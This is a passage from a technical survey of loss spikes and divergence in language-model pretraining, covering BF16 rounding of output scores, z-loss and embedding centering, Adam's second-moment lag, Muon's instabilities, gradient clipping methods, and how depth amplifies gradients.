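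Kar shows that AdamW's unequal scaling can give rare tokens less probability than their frequency warrants, an effect that exact arithmetic would not remove. The small language model, trained on batches of 256 examples, typically gave tokens expected to appear fewer than 0.05 times per batch a probability about 7% of their true frequency. In pretraining with millions of tokens per batch, only extremely rare tokens would be affected.

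### How rounding turns drift into error

BF16 rounding can blur the differences between scores well before their average reaches 1,000. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example in which the correct token has a score of 128.5 and ten other tokens have scores of 128, giving the correct token a probability of 0.142. BF16 values just above 128 are 1 apart, so 128.5 rounds to 128, all eleven scores tie, and the probability falls to 0.091. The loss on that token rises by 0.44 nats.

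The error depends on how large the average score is compared with the spread of the scores. An average of 5 with a spread of 5 is safe. With the same spread around an average of 1,000, neighboring BF16 values are 4 apart, so many tokens round to the same score.

### Training small models far past the usual budget

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tests whether this rounding makes training runs fail. Chen and colleagues trained transformers on web text with AdamW and used query-key normalization so that attention scores could not cause the failures. They turned off weight decay because their early experiments suggested that it delays failures.

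They first trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, or about 240 tokens per parameter. That is roughly 12 times the budget recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a widely used estimate of how to divide compute between model size and data. Runs with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 looked similar for most of training. Then, in several of the runs with higher rates, the output scores grew faster and faster, and the loss on held-out text rose steadily and did not recover.

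A second set of experiments changed only the precision of the output layer. The models had 28 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the Chinchilla budget. Chen and colleagues compared three settings:

- **FP32:** the output layer stores its weights and multiplies them in FP32.
- **Mixed precision:** it stores the weights in FP32 but multiplies in BF16.
- **Full BF16:** it also stores its weights and optimizer state in BF16.

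The table gives the number of runs, out of five with different seeds, that suffered delayed divergence.

| Output layer | Peak rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | not run | not run | not run | not run | 0 |
| Mixed precision | not run | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Full BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a rate of 0.1, the full-BF16 runs failed first and the mixed-precision runs later. Regular comparisons with FP32 scores recomputed from the same hidden states showed that the difference from the BF16 scores grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Scores grew in the FP32 runs too, but those runs remained stable, which is the best evidence that the drift causes failures through rounding.

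The early failures in full BF16 are harder to interpret, because that setting also erases small weight updates.

It is much less clear how often this happens in production. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that findings from unusually high learning rates may not fully transfer to larger models. With mixed precision, no run failed at a learning rate of 0.01 or below, and the first failures came at 0.03, nearly 40 times the peak rate of even the smallest K2-Horizon model.

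Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the original problem. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, they followed the setup of Wortsman and colleagues with models of 19 and 150 million parameters, first in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and then in the Google code that the original experiments were based on. The scores did not drift toward negative infinity in either case. Liu and colleagues suspect a peculiarity of JAX and Flax, Google's machine-learning software, when it runs on Google's own chips. They point out that among developers of open models, only Google seems to discuss the problem.

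Their explanation is too narrow. Chen and colleagues also used JAX and Flax, but ran the 404-million-parameter experiments on NVIDIA chips. The problem has also appeared outside Google. *Baichuan 2* (2023), by developers in China, reports that the size of the model's output embeddings was prone to instability and that scores could become very large. The developers normalized the output embeddings and added a penalty on the largest score. Part of their concern, though, was that large scores made the finished model's text generation sensitive to a setting that discourages repetition.

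### Penalizing large scores

The oldest remedy, z-loss, came from the PaLM team. It adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L+\lambda\,(\ln Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{z_j},\qquad \lambda=10^{-4}$$

Adding $c$ to every score adds $c$ to $\ln Z$, so this shift changes the penalty even though it leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The penalty's gradient for score $i$ is $2\lambda p_i\ln Z$. These gradients sum to $2\lambda\ln Z$ over the vocabulary, which pushes the scores back whenever $\ln Z$ moves away from zero. The penalty is only 0.01 nats at $\ln Z=10$, but it would reach 100 nats at $\ln Z=-1{,}000$.

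Z-loss takes almost no compute, and many open models use it. Chen and colleagues cite tests by the open-model project Marin in which removing z-loss made results substantially worse. Its weakness, as Stollenwerk and colleagues point out, is that one very high score raises $\ln Z$ sharply, but one very low score barely changes it. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, keeping $\ln Z$ at zero also forces the average score to −10.8 or below. That is small enough in magnitude to be safe in BF16, but individual low scores can still drift.

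Google's Gemma 2 instead keeps each score $z$ between −30 and 30 by replacing it with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which leaves small scores almost unchanged. This changes the model, so the same function has to stay in place after training.

### Centering the output embeddings

Centering removes the drift directly. After every optimizer step, it subtracts the average row from each row:

$$e_i\leftarrow e_i-\frac1V\sum_{k=1}^{V}e_k$$

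The average score becomes zero for every hidden state, and the differences between scores stay the same. The method has no setting to tune and needs only one average over the vocabulary per step. Stollenwerk and colleagues also tried a softer version that adds $10^{-4}\,\mu\cdot\mu$ to the loss.

They compared these methods in models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, using the learning-rate sensitivity measure of Wortsman and colleagues, where lower is better. For the largest model, the sensitivity was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with Gemma 2's limit on scores, and 0.06 with either form of centering. Some z-loss runs diverged at high learning rates. Whether a run diverges is partly chance, so the small gap between centering and the limit on scores is weak evidence that centering works better.

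The experiment also supports the rounding explanation in a way its designers did not emphasize. The baseline had no weight decay, and the output layer in these runs was separate from the input matrix, so centering could not have changed the loss in exact arithmetic. The large improvement from centering must therefore have come from smaller rounding errors.

### Momentum in place of AdamW

Chen and colleagues propose to stop the drift at its source, by training the output layer with plain momentum and the rest of the network with AdamW:

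$$u_t=\beta u_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad E_{t+1}=E_t-\eta_{\text{out}}\,u_t$$

The method does not scale entries individually, so the columns of the update still sum to zero. It stores one average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which saves memory. The output layer needs its own learning rate $\eta_{\text{out}}$. Without AdamW's scaling, the rows of rare tokens receive very small updates. Raising the momentum coefficient $\beta$ from the usual 0.9 to 0.99 makes a steady gradient accumulate to 100 times its size instead of 10, and this recovered most of the lost speed.

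The table shows the final loss of 404-million-parameter models at three very high learning rates. In these runs the normalization layers had no learned gains, which makes training more fragile.

| Output layer method | Peak rate 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.30 | diverged | diverged |
| AdamW with z-loss | 3.16 | 3.25 | diverged |
| AdamW with centering | 3.17 | 3.23 | diverged |
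| Momentum, $\beta=0.99$ | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Momentum was the most stable choice, but at a rate of 0.1 it gave a slightly higher loss than z-loss or centering. In 162-million-parameter models at the same rate, its loss was also higher than that of unmodified AdamW, at 3.68 against 3.64. When the output layer was stored entirely in BF16, runs with momentum avoided divergence but settled at a noticeably higher loss than runs with the other remedies. Developers who train at ordinary rates may therefore see little reason to prefer momentum to z-loss or centering.

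Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk had earlier proposed a compromise, Coupled Adam, which keeps AdamW's scaling but replaces the second moments in each column with their average over the vocabulary. Every row then gets the same scaling, which preserves the balance. They designed it to improve the embeddings, not to prevent divergence. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the loss from 3.03 to 2.97, but the gain disappeared in a larger model trained on much less data.

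### Computing the output layer in FP32

The most direct fix is to leave the drift alone and compute the scores in FP32, which stores 16 more binary digits than BF16. Scores would then have to be 65,536 times as large to have the same rounding error.

This fix also requires the most computing resources, because the output layer is one of the largest multiplications in the model and runs much more slowly in FP32. The scores take up twice as much memory, too. One K2-Horizon sequence of 8,192 tokens, with a vocabulary of 250,624, produces about 2 billion scores, which take up 4.1 gigabytes in BF16 and 8.2 in FP32. Z-loss, centering and momentum avoid the extra time and memory because they keep the scores small enough for BF16. In runs with five seeds each, all three prevented delayed divergence in the 28-million-parameter models and kept the rounding error low.

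### Learned gains and fast spikes

The output layer also takes part in some fast spikes. Some models leave out the learned gains that usually follow normalization, and adding them back is a much simpler change that largely removed these spikes. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of 162-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they had gains. The five models without gains all had fast spikes and sharp swings in the average output score. The five with gains all trained smoothly, and their loss curves nearly overlapped.

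Five matched pairs make a convincing comparison, although the learning rates were again far above normal. Models with the gains still diverged late in training. Skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only postponed the next spike, which suggests the problem was in the model's weights or the optimizer's state.

### The Slingshot effect

Rounding in the loss calculation can cause a different kind of spike. Researchers noticed it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic tasks, which memorized their training examples first and generalized much later, a delay known as grokking. After memorization, the loss stayed near zero for long stretches, jumped, recovered, and jumped again. The researchers called this the Slingshot mechanism. Liu and colleagues traced it to rounding, because the spikes disappeared when they stored the weights in FP32 but computed the loss in a 64-bit format.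 In most other explanations, the optimizer was the cause.

The problem starts when the network becomes very confident. Let $m$ be the margin by which the correct token's score exceeds the combined scores of all the others:

$$m=z_t-\ln\sum_{j\ne t}e^{z_j},\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The gradient for the correct score is $p_t-1$, a tiny negative number. To compute it, standard software first adds $e^{-m}$ to 1. Once $m$ exceeds about 16.6 in FP32, or 5.5 in BF16, the sum rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient for the correct score becomes exactly zero. The gradients for the other scores stay nonzero because the software never adds them to 1. With scores of 9, −9 and −9, the gradients should be about −0.00000003, +0.000000015 and +0.000000015, but the first is rounded to zero, so the three no longer sum to zero.

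AdamW amplifies the consequences. While the gradients are almost zero, the second moments shrink too, so even a small gradient can cause a large step. Eventually some example's margin falls back below the threshold, and its correct-score gradient suddenly returns. Liu and colleagues estimate that the returning gradient is about 40 times as large as the average one before it. AdamW's typical update in the final layer then jumps from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, which is in line with the updates they measured and enough to make predictions almost random.

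Researchers disagree somewhat about what pulls the margins back down. Liu and colleagues derive a feedback loop in which the missing gradient shifts the average output row, the shifted row moves the average hidden state, and both grow exponentially. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen point to weight decay or to the leftover updates from the other scores. Both groups agree that the process starts with the missing gradient.

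Barron and colleagues fix the calculation itself by computing the gradient for the correct score as minus the sum of the gradients for the other scores, so it never rounds to zero at these margins. This eliminated the spikes in both FP32 and BF16. On a task of adding numbers modulo 31, accuracy on unseen examples rose from 94% to 100%. On a harder task without weight decay, a single spike cut the original version's accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the repaired version reached 85%.

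Language models seldom reach such margins on a whole batch at once. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million parameters and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in predictable phrases such as "example.org". Slingshot spikes did not occur, probably because the remaining tokens kept the gradients, and therefore the second moments, from shrinking. Computing the loss in 64 bits did not reduce the drift of the average score, because the drift comes mainly from unequal token frequencies. After 100,000 steps the average was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss.

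Barron and colleagues likewise regard such extreme margins as uncommon in large-scale training, but their repair helped with delayed divergence. Chen and colleagues tried it in the 28-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.1. With the output layer in mixed precision, all five runs failed under the standard loss and none failed under the repaired loss, although the scores and their rounding errors kept growing. With the output layer entirely in BF16, all five runs still diverged under the repaired loss, but later.

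## Step size, curvature and the optimizer

A run can become unstable even when its scores stay small and its arithmetic is accurate. The 102-million-parameter transformers that failed at four times the normal learning rate had almost exact gradients at one of the worst moments. In such cases, the likely cause is that the step moves the weights too far for the local curvature of the loss.

### The stability limit on a quadratic

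The simplest model of this problem has a single parameter. Let $\theta$ be its distance from the best value and $h$ the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12 h\theta^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta h\,\theta_t=(1-\eta h)\,\theta_t$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate $\eta$ must stay below $2/h$.

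With a curvature of 100, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 for gradient descent to converge. A rate of 0.019 multiplies the error by −0.9 at each step, so the parameter jumps to the other side of the minimum but lands 10% closer to it. A rate of 0.021 multiplies the error by −1.1. After 50 steps the error is about 117 times as large, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the error, is about 13,800 times as large.

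Near any point, a network's loss is roughly a quadratic in billions of dimensions, and each direction has its own curvature. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate for all of them. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.019 is almost too high for the first but removes only 1.9% of the error per step in the second.

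Momentum raises the limit. For an optimizer that follows a running average of gradients, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, derive the condition

$$\eta h<\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{1-\beta_1}$$

At the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ the right side is 38, or 19 times the limit without momentum.

Random batches lower the limit, because the noise in a batch's gradient grows with the loss and then raises the loss further. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, give the limit $\gamma$ for a class of linear models trained on small batches of $B$ examples, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$:

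$$\frac1B\sum_i\frac{\gamma\lambda_i}{2-\gamma\lambda_i}=1$$

With 1,024 directions of curvature 1 and batches of eight examples, $\gamma$ is about 0.016. The limit without batch noise would be 2.

Their simulations also produced loss spikes, which is surprising because gradient descent on a quadratic loss either converges or diverges when it uses the full dataset. With small batches and heavy-tailed inputs, in which a few components account for most of the variation, the loss spiked and recovered as the learning rate approached the limit. With more evenly spread inputs, it diverged smoothly. Spikes therefore don't require a complicated loss surface. But the models had only 1,024 features, so the results don't show that heavy-tailed data causes the spikes in large language models.

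### The edge of stability

In a real network the curvature changes during training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, tends to increase the sharpness until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. In this regime, known as the edge of stability, the loss rises and falls over short stretches but declines over longer ones.

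Training doesn't diverge at this point, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. The weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow until higher-order terms in the loss push the weights toward a flatter region. The sharpness then drops below the limit and the swings die down. The learning rate therefore largely determines how sharp the solution becomes. The sharpness ends up near 200 at a rate of 0.01 and near 100 at 0.02.

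A sharpness above $2/\eta$ is not enough to produce a spike. For a step along the gradient $g$, with $H$ the matrix of curvatures, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L(\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\|g\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^\top Hg$$

The loss rises only if the curvature along the gradient, $g^\top Hg/\|g\|^2$, exceeds $2/\eta$. Bai and colleagues confirmed this in a two-layer network trained on 20 data points. At step 416 the sharpness was already above this limit, but the loss was still falling. The loss spiked at step 580, when the gradient had turned far enough toward the sharpest direction.

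Muon changes part of this picture. In the one-parameter quadratic, several things happen at exactly $\eta h=2$. The loss stops falling from one step to the next, each update exactly reverses the previous one, and the iteration is on the border between convergence and divergence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, show that these events separate under Muon. For Muon without momentum, they derive the expected change in loss over one step:

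$$\mathbb E[\Delta L]=\frac{\eta^2\|G\|_*}{2}\left(s-\frac{2\rho}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the normalized curvature along Muon's update, and $\|G\|_*$ measures the size of the full gradient. The factor $\rho$ is the share of the possible descent that remains after batch noise disturbs the update. With the full dataset, $\rho$ is 1 and the limit is again $2/\eta$. The paper also proves, under mild conditions, that $s$ cannot settle at a fixed distance below its limit.

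They then trained a 130-million-parameter language model on 5.23 billion tokens at four peak learning rates. In every run, $s$ rose to $2\rho/\eta$ and stayed close to it. The curvature in the worst direction was much larger and reached its own limit of $2/\eta$ later. Consecutive updates were almost at right angles, with a median cosine between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. When they added the usual momentum of 0.95, the median cosine rose to +0.71, but $s$ still hovered near its limit. The curvature followed the same pattern in runs without momentum at 1 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

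Another experiment shows why a temporary rise in loss is weak evidence that a learning rate is too high. At step 7,000 of a 130-million-parameter run, Chen and colleagues doubled the rate from 0.04 to 0.08, which put $s$ 88% above its limit. The loss at first tended to rise, but after 1,000 more steps $s$ was within 0.3% of the limit. After both runs had finished their decay phase, the run with the doubled rate had a lower validation loss than the run with the original rate.

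These results suggest that a healthy run can spend most of its time at the limit. It then has little room for a sudden increase in step length, and AdamW can produce one.

### Adam's lagging second moment

AdamW's effective learning rate for a parameter is $\eta/\sqrt v$, where $v$ is the second moment. This rate rises when gradients shrink, as it did before the Slingshot spikes, and can destabilize training because $v$ responds with a delay when the gradients grow again.

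Suppose a parameter's gradient has been close to zero for thousands of steps and then becomes steady at some value. After $k$ steps at that value, the length of the update is

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1^k}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}$$

If the new gradient is much larger than the old one, its size cancels out. The table gives the step as a multiple of the learning rate, with $\beta_1=0.9$.

| Steps since the gradient became steady | $\beta_2=0.999$ | $\beta_2=0.95$ |
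|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The first moment adjusts to the new gradient in about 20 steps, but with $\beta_2=0.999$ the second moment takes thousands, so the update's numerator is nearly at full size while its denominator is still small. A typical step is also only about 0.23 times the learning rate when the gradient's sign changes at random from step to step, because the average mostly cancels. The tenth step in the example is therefore about 28 times a typical step with $\beta_2=0.999$ and 4.5 times with 0.95.

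Bai and colleagues showed that this delay alone can cause a loss spike. They used Adam to minimize $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with $\beta_2=0.99$ and learning rates from 0.001 to 1. Plain gradient descent converges on this function at any learning rate below 2. In each Adam run, the loss fell smoothly at first and then shot up when $\eta/\sqrt v$ reached about 38, the stability limit for $\beta_1=0.9$.

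In one run, the gradient had fallen to about $10^{-15}$ before the spike, so it no longer affected $v$, which shrank by 1% per step. The loss began to rise at step 782. The gradient grew too, but it had started so small that $v$ kept shrinking for dozens more steps, and the loss kept rising until step 845. With $\beta_2=0.9$, $v$ reacted almost at once, and the loss rose only slightly.

Batch noise normally keeps a language model's gradients far above $10^{-15}$, so this example is extreme. Bai and colleagues found the same mechanism in fully connected networks, image networks and small transformers. Tian and Paquette report a more realistic case, in which a transformer language model spiked when they set $\beta_2$ close to 1. Their simulation predicted the spikes from a saved checkpoint, and varying $\beta_2$ on a schedule during training avoided them and improved the model.

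Lowering $\beta_2$ does not remove spikes altogether. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Molybog, Albert and colleagues at Meta trained models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, all with $\beta_2=0.95$. The two smallest models showed no explosive divergence, and the 65-billion model had moderate instability. The largest had prominent spikes, although it recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps.

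Molybog and colleagues attribute the instability to gradients that become correlated over time. Adam works well, they argue, when the gradients at successive steps are nearly independent, because $v$ then approximates the curvature. They model each gradient entry as a persistent part of size $r$ plus fresh random noise of size 1. If $r$ is small, the noise mostly cancels in the first moment and the updates in a layer follow a bell curve, as they observed during healthy training. If $r$ is large, every entry's step approaches the full learning rate, more than four times its typical length. According to the theory, the weights then move a long way in a direction almost unrelated to the direction of descent.

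The theory fits the observation that spikes start suddenly and often end on their own. But the four models also differed in depth, batch size and learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. The researchers blamed Adam partly because every large run until then had used it, and acknowledged that only a large run with a different optimizer could settle the question. Muon runs have since spiked too, so Adam is not the only source, though most of those runs still use AdamW for some parameters.

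### Clipping gradients and resetting momentum

The standard defense against an unusually large gradient is global norm clipping. With a limit $c$, it replaces the gradient by

$$g^*=g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Clipping the gradient's norm preserves its direction. With AdamW, clipping does not directly limit the size of the update, because AdamW largely cancels the gradient's scale. Clipping mainly helps by keeping one abnormal gradient from dominating AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square for many steps.

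A fixed limit on the gradient norm becomes less useful as training proceeds. *ZCLIP* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 1.0. Early in a run, the average norm might be 0.8, and a gradient with a norm of 1.2 is cut to 1.0. Later, the average might be 0.2, and a gradient with a norm of 0.9 passes unchanged, although it is 4.5 times the average.

Their method, ZClip, follows the gradient norm with a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It computes $z=(\|g\|-\mu)/\sigma$ and, if $z$ exceeds 2.5, reduces the norm to

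$$\mu+\frac{2.5^2}{z}\,\sigma$$

The more extreme a gradient is, the closer ZClip brings its norm to the mean. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a norm of 0.9 is 14 standard deviations above the mean, and ZClip cuts it to 0.22. It then updates the mean and standard deviation with the reduced norm, so a spike doesn't loosen the limit for later steps.

Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip on a 1-billion-parameter model. At a peak learning rate of 0.003, runs without clipping and with a fixed limit of 1.0 both diverged early, but the ZClip run remained stable. ZClip also failed in their most extreme settings. Clipping of any kind can do little when the problem is in the weights, and neither clipping nor switching to Muon fixed the Marin project's 32-billion-parameter run.

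Global clipping also scales the gradients of all parameters by the same factor, so a spike in a few of them shrinks the updates for the rest. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined individual gradient entries in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. During the first 1,000 steps, some entries jumped to as much as 1,000 times their usual size, often alongside small bumps in the loss. Setting the spiked entries to zero improved the final loss of the 60-million-parameter model, so the spikes were harmful.

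They also simulated how long one spike affects Adam. The first moment recovered in about 50 steps, but the second was still inflated after 200, and steps for the affected parameter are too small during that time. SPAM therefore does two things:

- **Clipping by entry:** when an entry is far larger than the square root of its second moment, SPAM cuts it back to a fixed multiple of that root.
- **Momentum resets:** at regular intervals SPAM sets both moments to zero, then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

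SPAM reached a lower loss than Adam at each of the three sizes tested, the largest of which was 1 billion parameters. The simulated delay depends heavily on setting $\beta_2=0.999$, which means a spike's contribution to the second moment takes about 700 steps to halve. At 0.95, the value in many large runs, it halves in about 14 steps, so periodic resets probably help those runs much less.

### Why Muon has its own instability

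Muon keeps no second moment, so it avoids Adam's delay. Its weakness comes from setting all of an update's singular values (the update's strength in each direction) to about 1.

Suppose a momentum matrix has singular values of 1, 0.1 and 0.001. A plain momentum step would move the weights in those proportions. Muon moves them equally in all three directions, which amplifies the weakest a thousandfold relative to the strongest. If the weakest direction is mostly batch noise, Muon takes as large a step along that noise as it does along the signal.

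Muon's weights can grow very large because each update can add up to the learning rate $\eta$ to the strength of a weight matrix in some direction, however small the gradient is there. At a learning rate of 0.2, a thousand updates that push the same way can add 200. In *MUSEC*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) trained a model with 613 million parameters at this rate, and the largest singular values of its weight matrices reached 300 to 400 and swung widely despite tuned weight decay. Kimi K2's QK-Clip limited the growth of the query and key matrices but left the rest of the model's weights elevated.

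Muon can also overshoot because its update does not shrink with the gradient. In one dimension, Muon moves the parameter by $\eta$ toward the minimum. With $\eta=0.01$, an error of 0.003 becomes −0.007, then 0.003 again, and keeps alternating between the two. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, prove a more general version of this result for a simplified matrix problem, where the largest usable step shrinks with the remaining error.

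In one test on a small language model and a tiny Shakespeare dataset, Muon at a constant learning rate cut the loss quickly for about 500 steps, then stalled at a relatively high loss. Lowering the rate over time reduced the stall but slowed early progress, whereas switching to AdamW partway through kept the early gains and improved later training. Because the dataset is so small, the result may be weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

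### Limiting updates by direction

Several 2026 papers respond to these problems by limiting the strength of individual directions or the size of individual matrices' updates. Among them, *MUSEC*, *MuCon* (Yi, 2026) and *ENERGYCAL* (Fujitake, 2026) modify Muon, while *CAST* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) modifies gradients before AdamW receives them.

| Method | What it clips or rescales | Largest model tested | Main result |
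|---|---|---|---|
| Musec | Singular values of Muon's momentum | 1.63 billion parameters | Stable at learning rates where Muon diverged |
| MuCon | Singular values of the matrix that Muon would equalize | None | Numerical analysis only |
| EnergyCal | Size of Muon's updates to the experts in an MoE model | 4 billion parameters | 96% less excess loss from spikes |
| CAST | Singular values of the gradient | 19 billion parameters, about 0.65 billion active per token | 1 gradient spike, against 38 with global clipping |

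Musec clips singular values instead of equalizing them, so $\sigma$ becomes $\min(\sigma,D)$. With a threshold $D$ of 0.5, the values 1, 0.1 and 0.001 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. This keeps strong directions from dominating the update without amplifying weak ones. Exact clipping would require a compute-intensive decomposition of every matrix at every step, so the practical version uses the smooth function $D\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+D^2}$, which needs only matrix multiplications.

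MuCon uses the same clipping rule. Yi's analysis explains that the smooth version is attractive because methods that compute the exact clip without a full decomposition have to divide by quantities close to $|\sigma-D|$, which makes them unreliable when singular values lie near the threshold $D$. Yi reports no training runs, so the analysis provides no evidence about MuCon's effect on training stability.

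Liu and colleagues compared Musec with Muon, QK-Clip, and SPECTRA, an earlier method that also clips singular values. They tested three model sizes and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8. At low rates the methods reached similar losses. At the highest rate Muon diverged at every size, and QK-Clip either diverged or ended with a much worse loss, while Musec and SPECTRA remained stable. Both kept the largest singular values of the weights below 10.

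SPECTRA did about as well as Musec, although it does not feed the clipped momentum back into the next step, so the benefit seems to come from clipping and not from Musec's design. The main gain in these results was a wider range of safe learning rates, since a well-tuned Muon did equally well.

EnergyCal addresses a problem specific to MoE models. An expert that receives no tokens in a batch still has momentum from earlier batches, and Muon still applies an update. EnergyCal measures the update's energy $e$, the sum of its squared entries divided by the matrix's smaller dimension. The energy would be 1 if Muon had equalized all directions perfectly. When it is below 0.8, EnergyCal multiplies the update by

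$$q=\left(\frac{e}{0.8}\right)^{p},\qquad p=0.5\ \text{or}\ 1$$

Fujitake measured one update, for an expert without current tokens, that was concentrated almost entirely in a single direction. The update's energy was about 0.004, so EnergyCal with $p=1$ would shrink it to about 0.5% of its size.

In the main test, Fujitake trained a 4-billion-parameter MoE model on 1.31 billion tokens, with three seeds per setting, and added up how far the loss rose above its recent median during spikes. This total averaged 85 nats with Muon, 4.3 with EnergyCal at $p=0.5$, and 2.6 at $p=1$. Final validation loss improved only from 3.190 to 3.186. A second test, with a Muon variant that holds the size of the weights fixed, showed a larger reduction of 99.5%, but the two settings also had different learning rates.

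EnergyCal reduced the experts' updates by only 3% to 4% on average, and Fujitake did not test a uniform reduction of that size, so it is unclear whether the energy measurement matters. The method also did not stop individual spikes when he applied it at the last moment. In two cases he returned to a saved state just before a spike and changed one update. Even when he froze the suspect expert matrices completely, the loss rose from about 4.2 to 6.3 in one case and to 6.9 in the other, almost exactly as it had without the change. The benefit in full runs may therefore come from many small corrections over thousands of steps.

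CAST applies the smooth clipping function to gradients in an AdamW run. It divides each gradient matrix by its typical row and column sizes, taken from AdamW's second moment. It clips the result at a threshold of 1.3 times the recent strength of that matrix's clipped gradients, then restores the original scale. The experts and embeddings, which make up much of the model, have a simpler limit based on their recent gradient norms.

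Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan compared CAST with nine other ways of processing gradients over 5,000 steps and 84 billion tokens. They counted a spike whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded twice its median over the previous 100 steps.

| Method | Gradient spikes | Largest gradient norm | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1 | 0.55 | 1.874 |
| AdaGC, which adapts a limit for each tensor | 6 | 1.05 | 1.887 |
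| Global clipping | 38 | 15.2 | 1.896 |
| ZClip | 75 | 919 | 1.894 |

ZClip had more spikes than ordinary global clipping on this MoE model, so its success at 1 billion parameters did not carry over. AdaGC, which does not clip by direction, removed most of the spikes. CAST's adaptive threshold mattered more than its rescaling of rows and columns, since validation loss was 1.875 without the rescaling and 1.922 with a fixed threshold. Each step took about 2% longer with CAST than with a fixed threshold and no rescaling.

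Each setting in this comparison had only one seed, so small differences in loss could be due to chance. Each run was also too short to reveal delayed divergence, using about 0.6% as many tokens as the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining.

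## Deep residual stacks and mixture-of-experts routing

Gradient clipping acts on a gradient that has already been computed. The size of that gradient depends partly on the layers it passes through on its way back from the loss. Each layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network (or experts), and each sub-layer adds its own correction to the hidden state. The K2-Horizon flagship has 61 layers and therefore 122 sub-layers.

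### How depth amplifies a disturbance

Each sub-layer $F_l$ adds its output to the residual path, so $x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$. A small disturbance $\delta$ in the hidden state $x_l$ then becomes $(I+J_l)\,\delta$, where $J_l$ is the matrix of the sub-layer's derivatives. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual path, which carries the disturbance forward unchanged, and $J_l$ adds the sub-layer's response. The gradient crosses the same matrices in reverse order, which gives a limit on its size after $M$ sub-layers:

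$$\Big\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_1}\Big\|\le\Big\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_{M+1}}\Big\|\prod_{l=1}^{M}\big(1+\|J_l\|\big)$$

Here $\|J_l\|$ is the largest factor by which the sub-layer can stretch a disturbance. If it is 0.01 everywhere, 122 sub-layers can enlarge a gradient by a factor of at most 3.4. At 0.05 the limit is 385, and at 0.1 it is about 112,000. Real growth is much slower, because the limit would be reached only if every sub-layer stretched the disturbance in the same direction. But the calculation shows why a modest rise in the sub-layers' response can matter in a deep model. Depth also makes models more fragile when their data is noisy.

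### Small sub-layers and a large shortcut

Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, used this limit to look for settings that prevent spikes. They assumed that a sudden growth in the gradient norm causes the loss to spike. For a feed-forward sub-layer, their estimate of the largest amplification is

$$1+\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\big(\sqrt d+\sqrt{d_{\text{ff}}}\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the sub-layer's two weight matrices, $\sigma_x$ is that of the hidden state, $d$ is the model's width and $d_{\text{ff}}$ the width inside the feed-forward network. Attention has a similar formula. The hidden state's size appears in the denominator because each sub-layer normalizes its input. If the entries have a typical size of 0.01, normalization multiplies them by 100, along with any disturbance they contain.

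The formula leads to two conditions:

- **Small sub-layers:** the weights inside the sub-layers should start small.
- **Large shortcut:** the hidden state on the residual path, which the paper calls the shortcut, should start with a standard deviation near 1.

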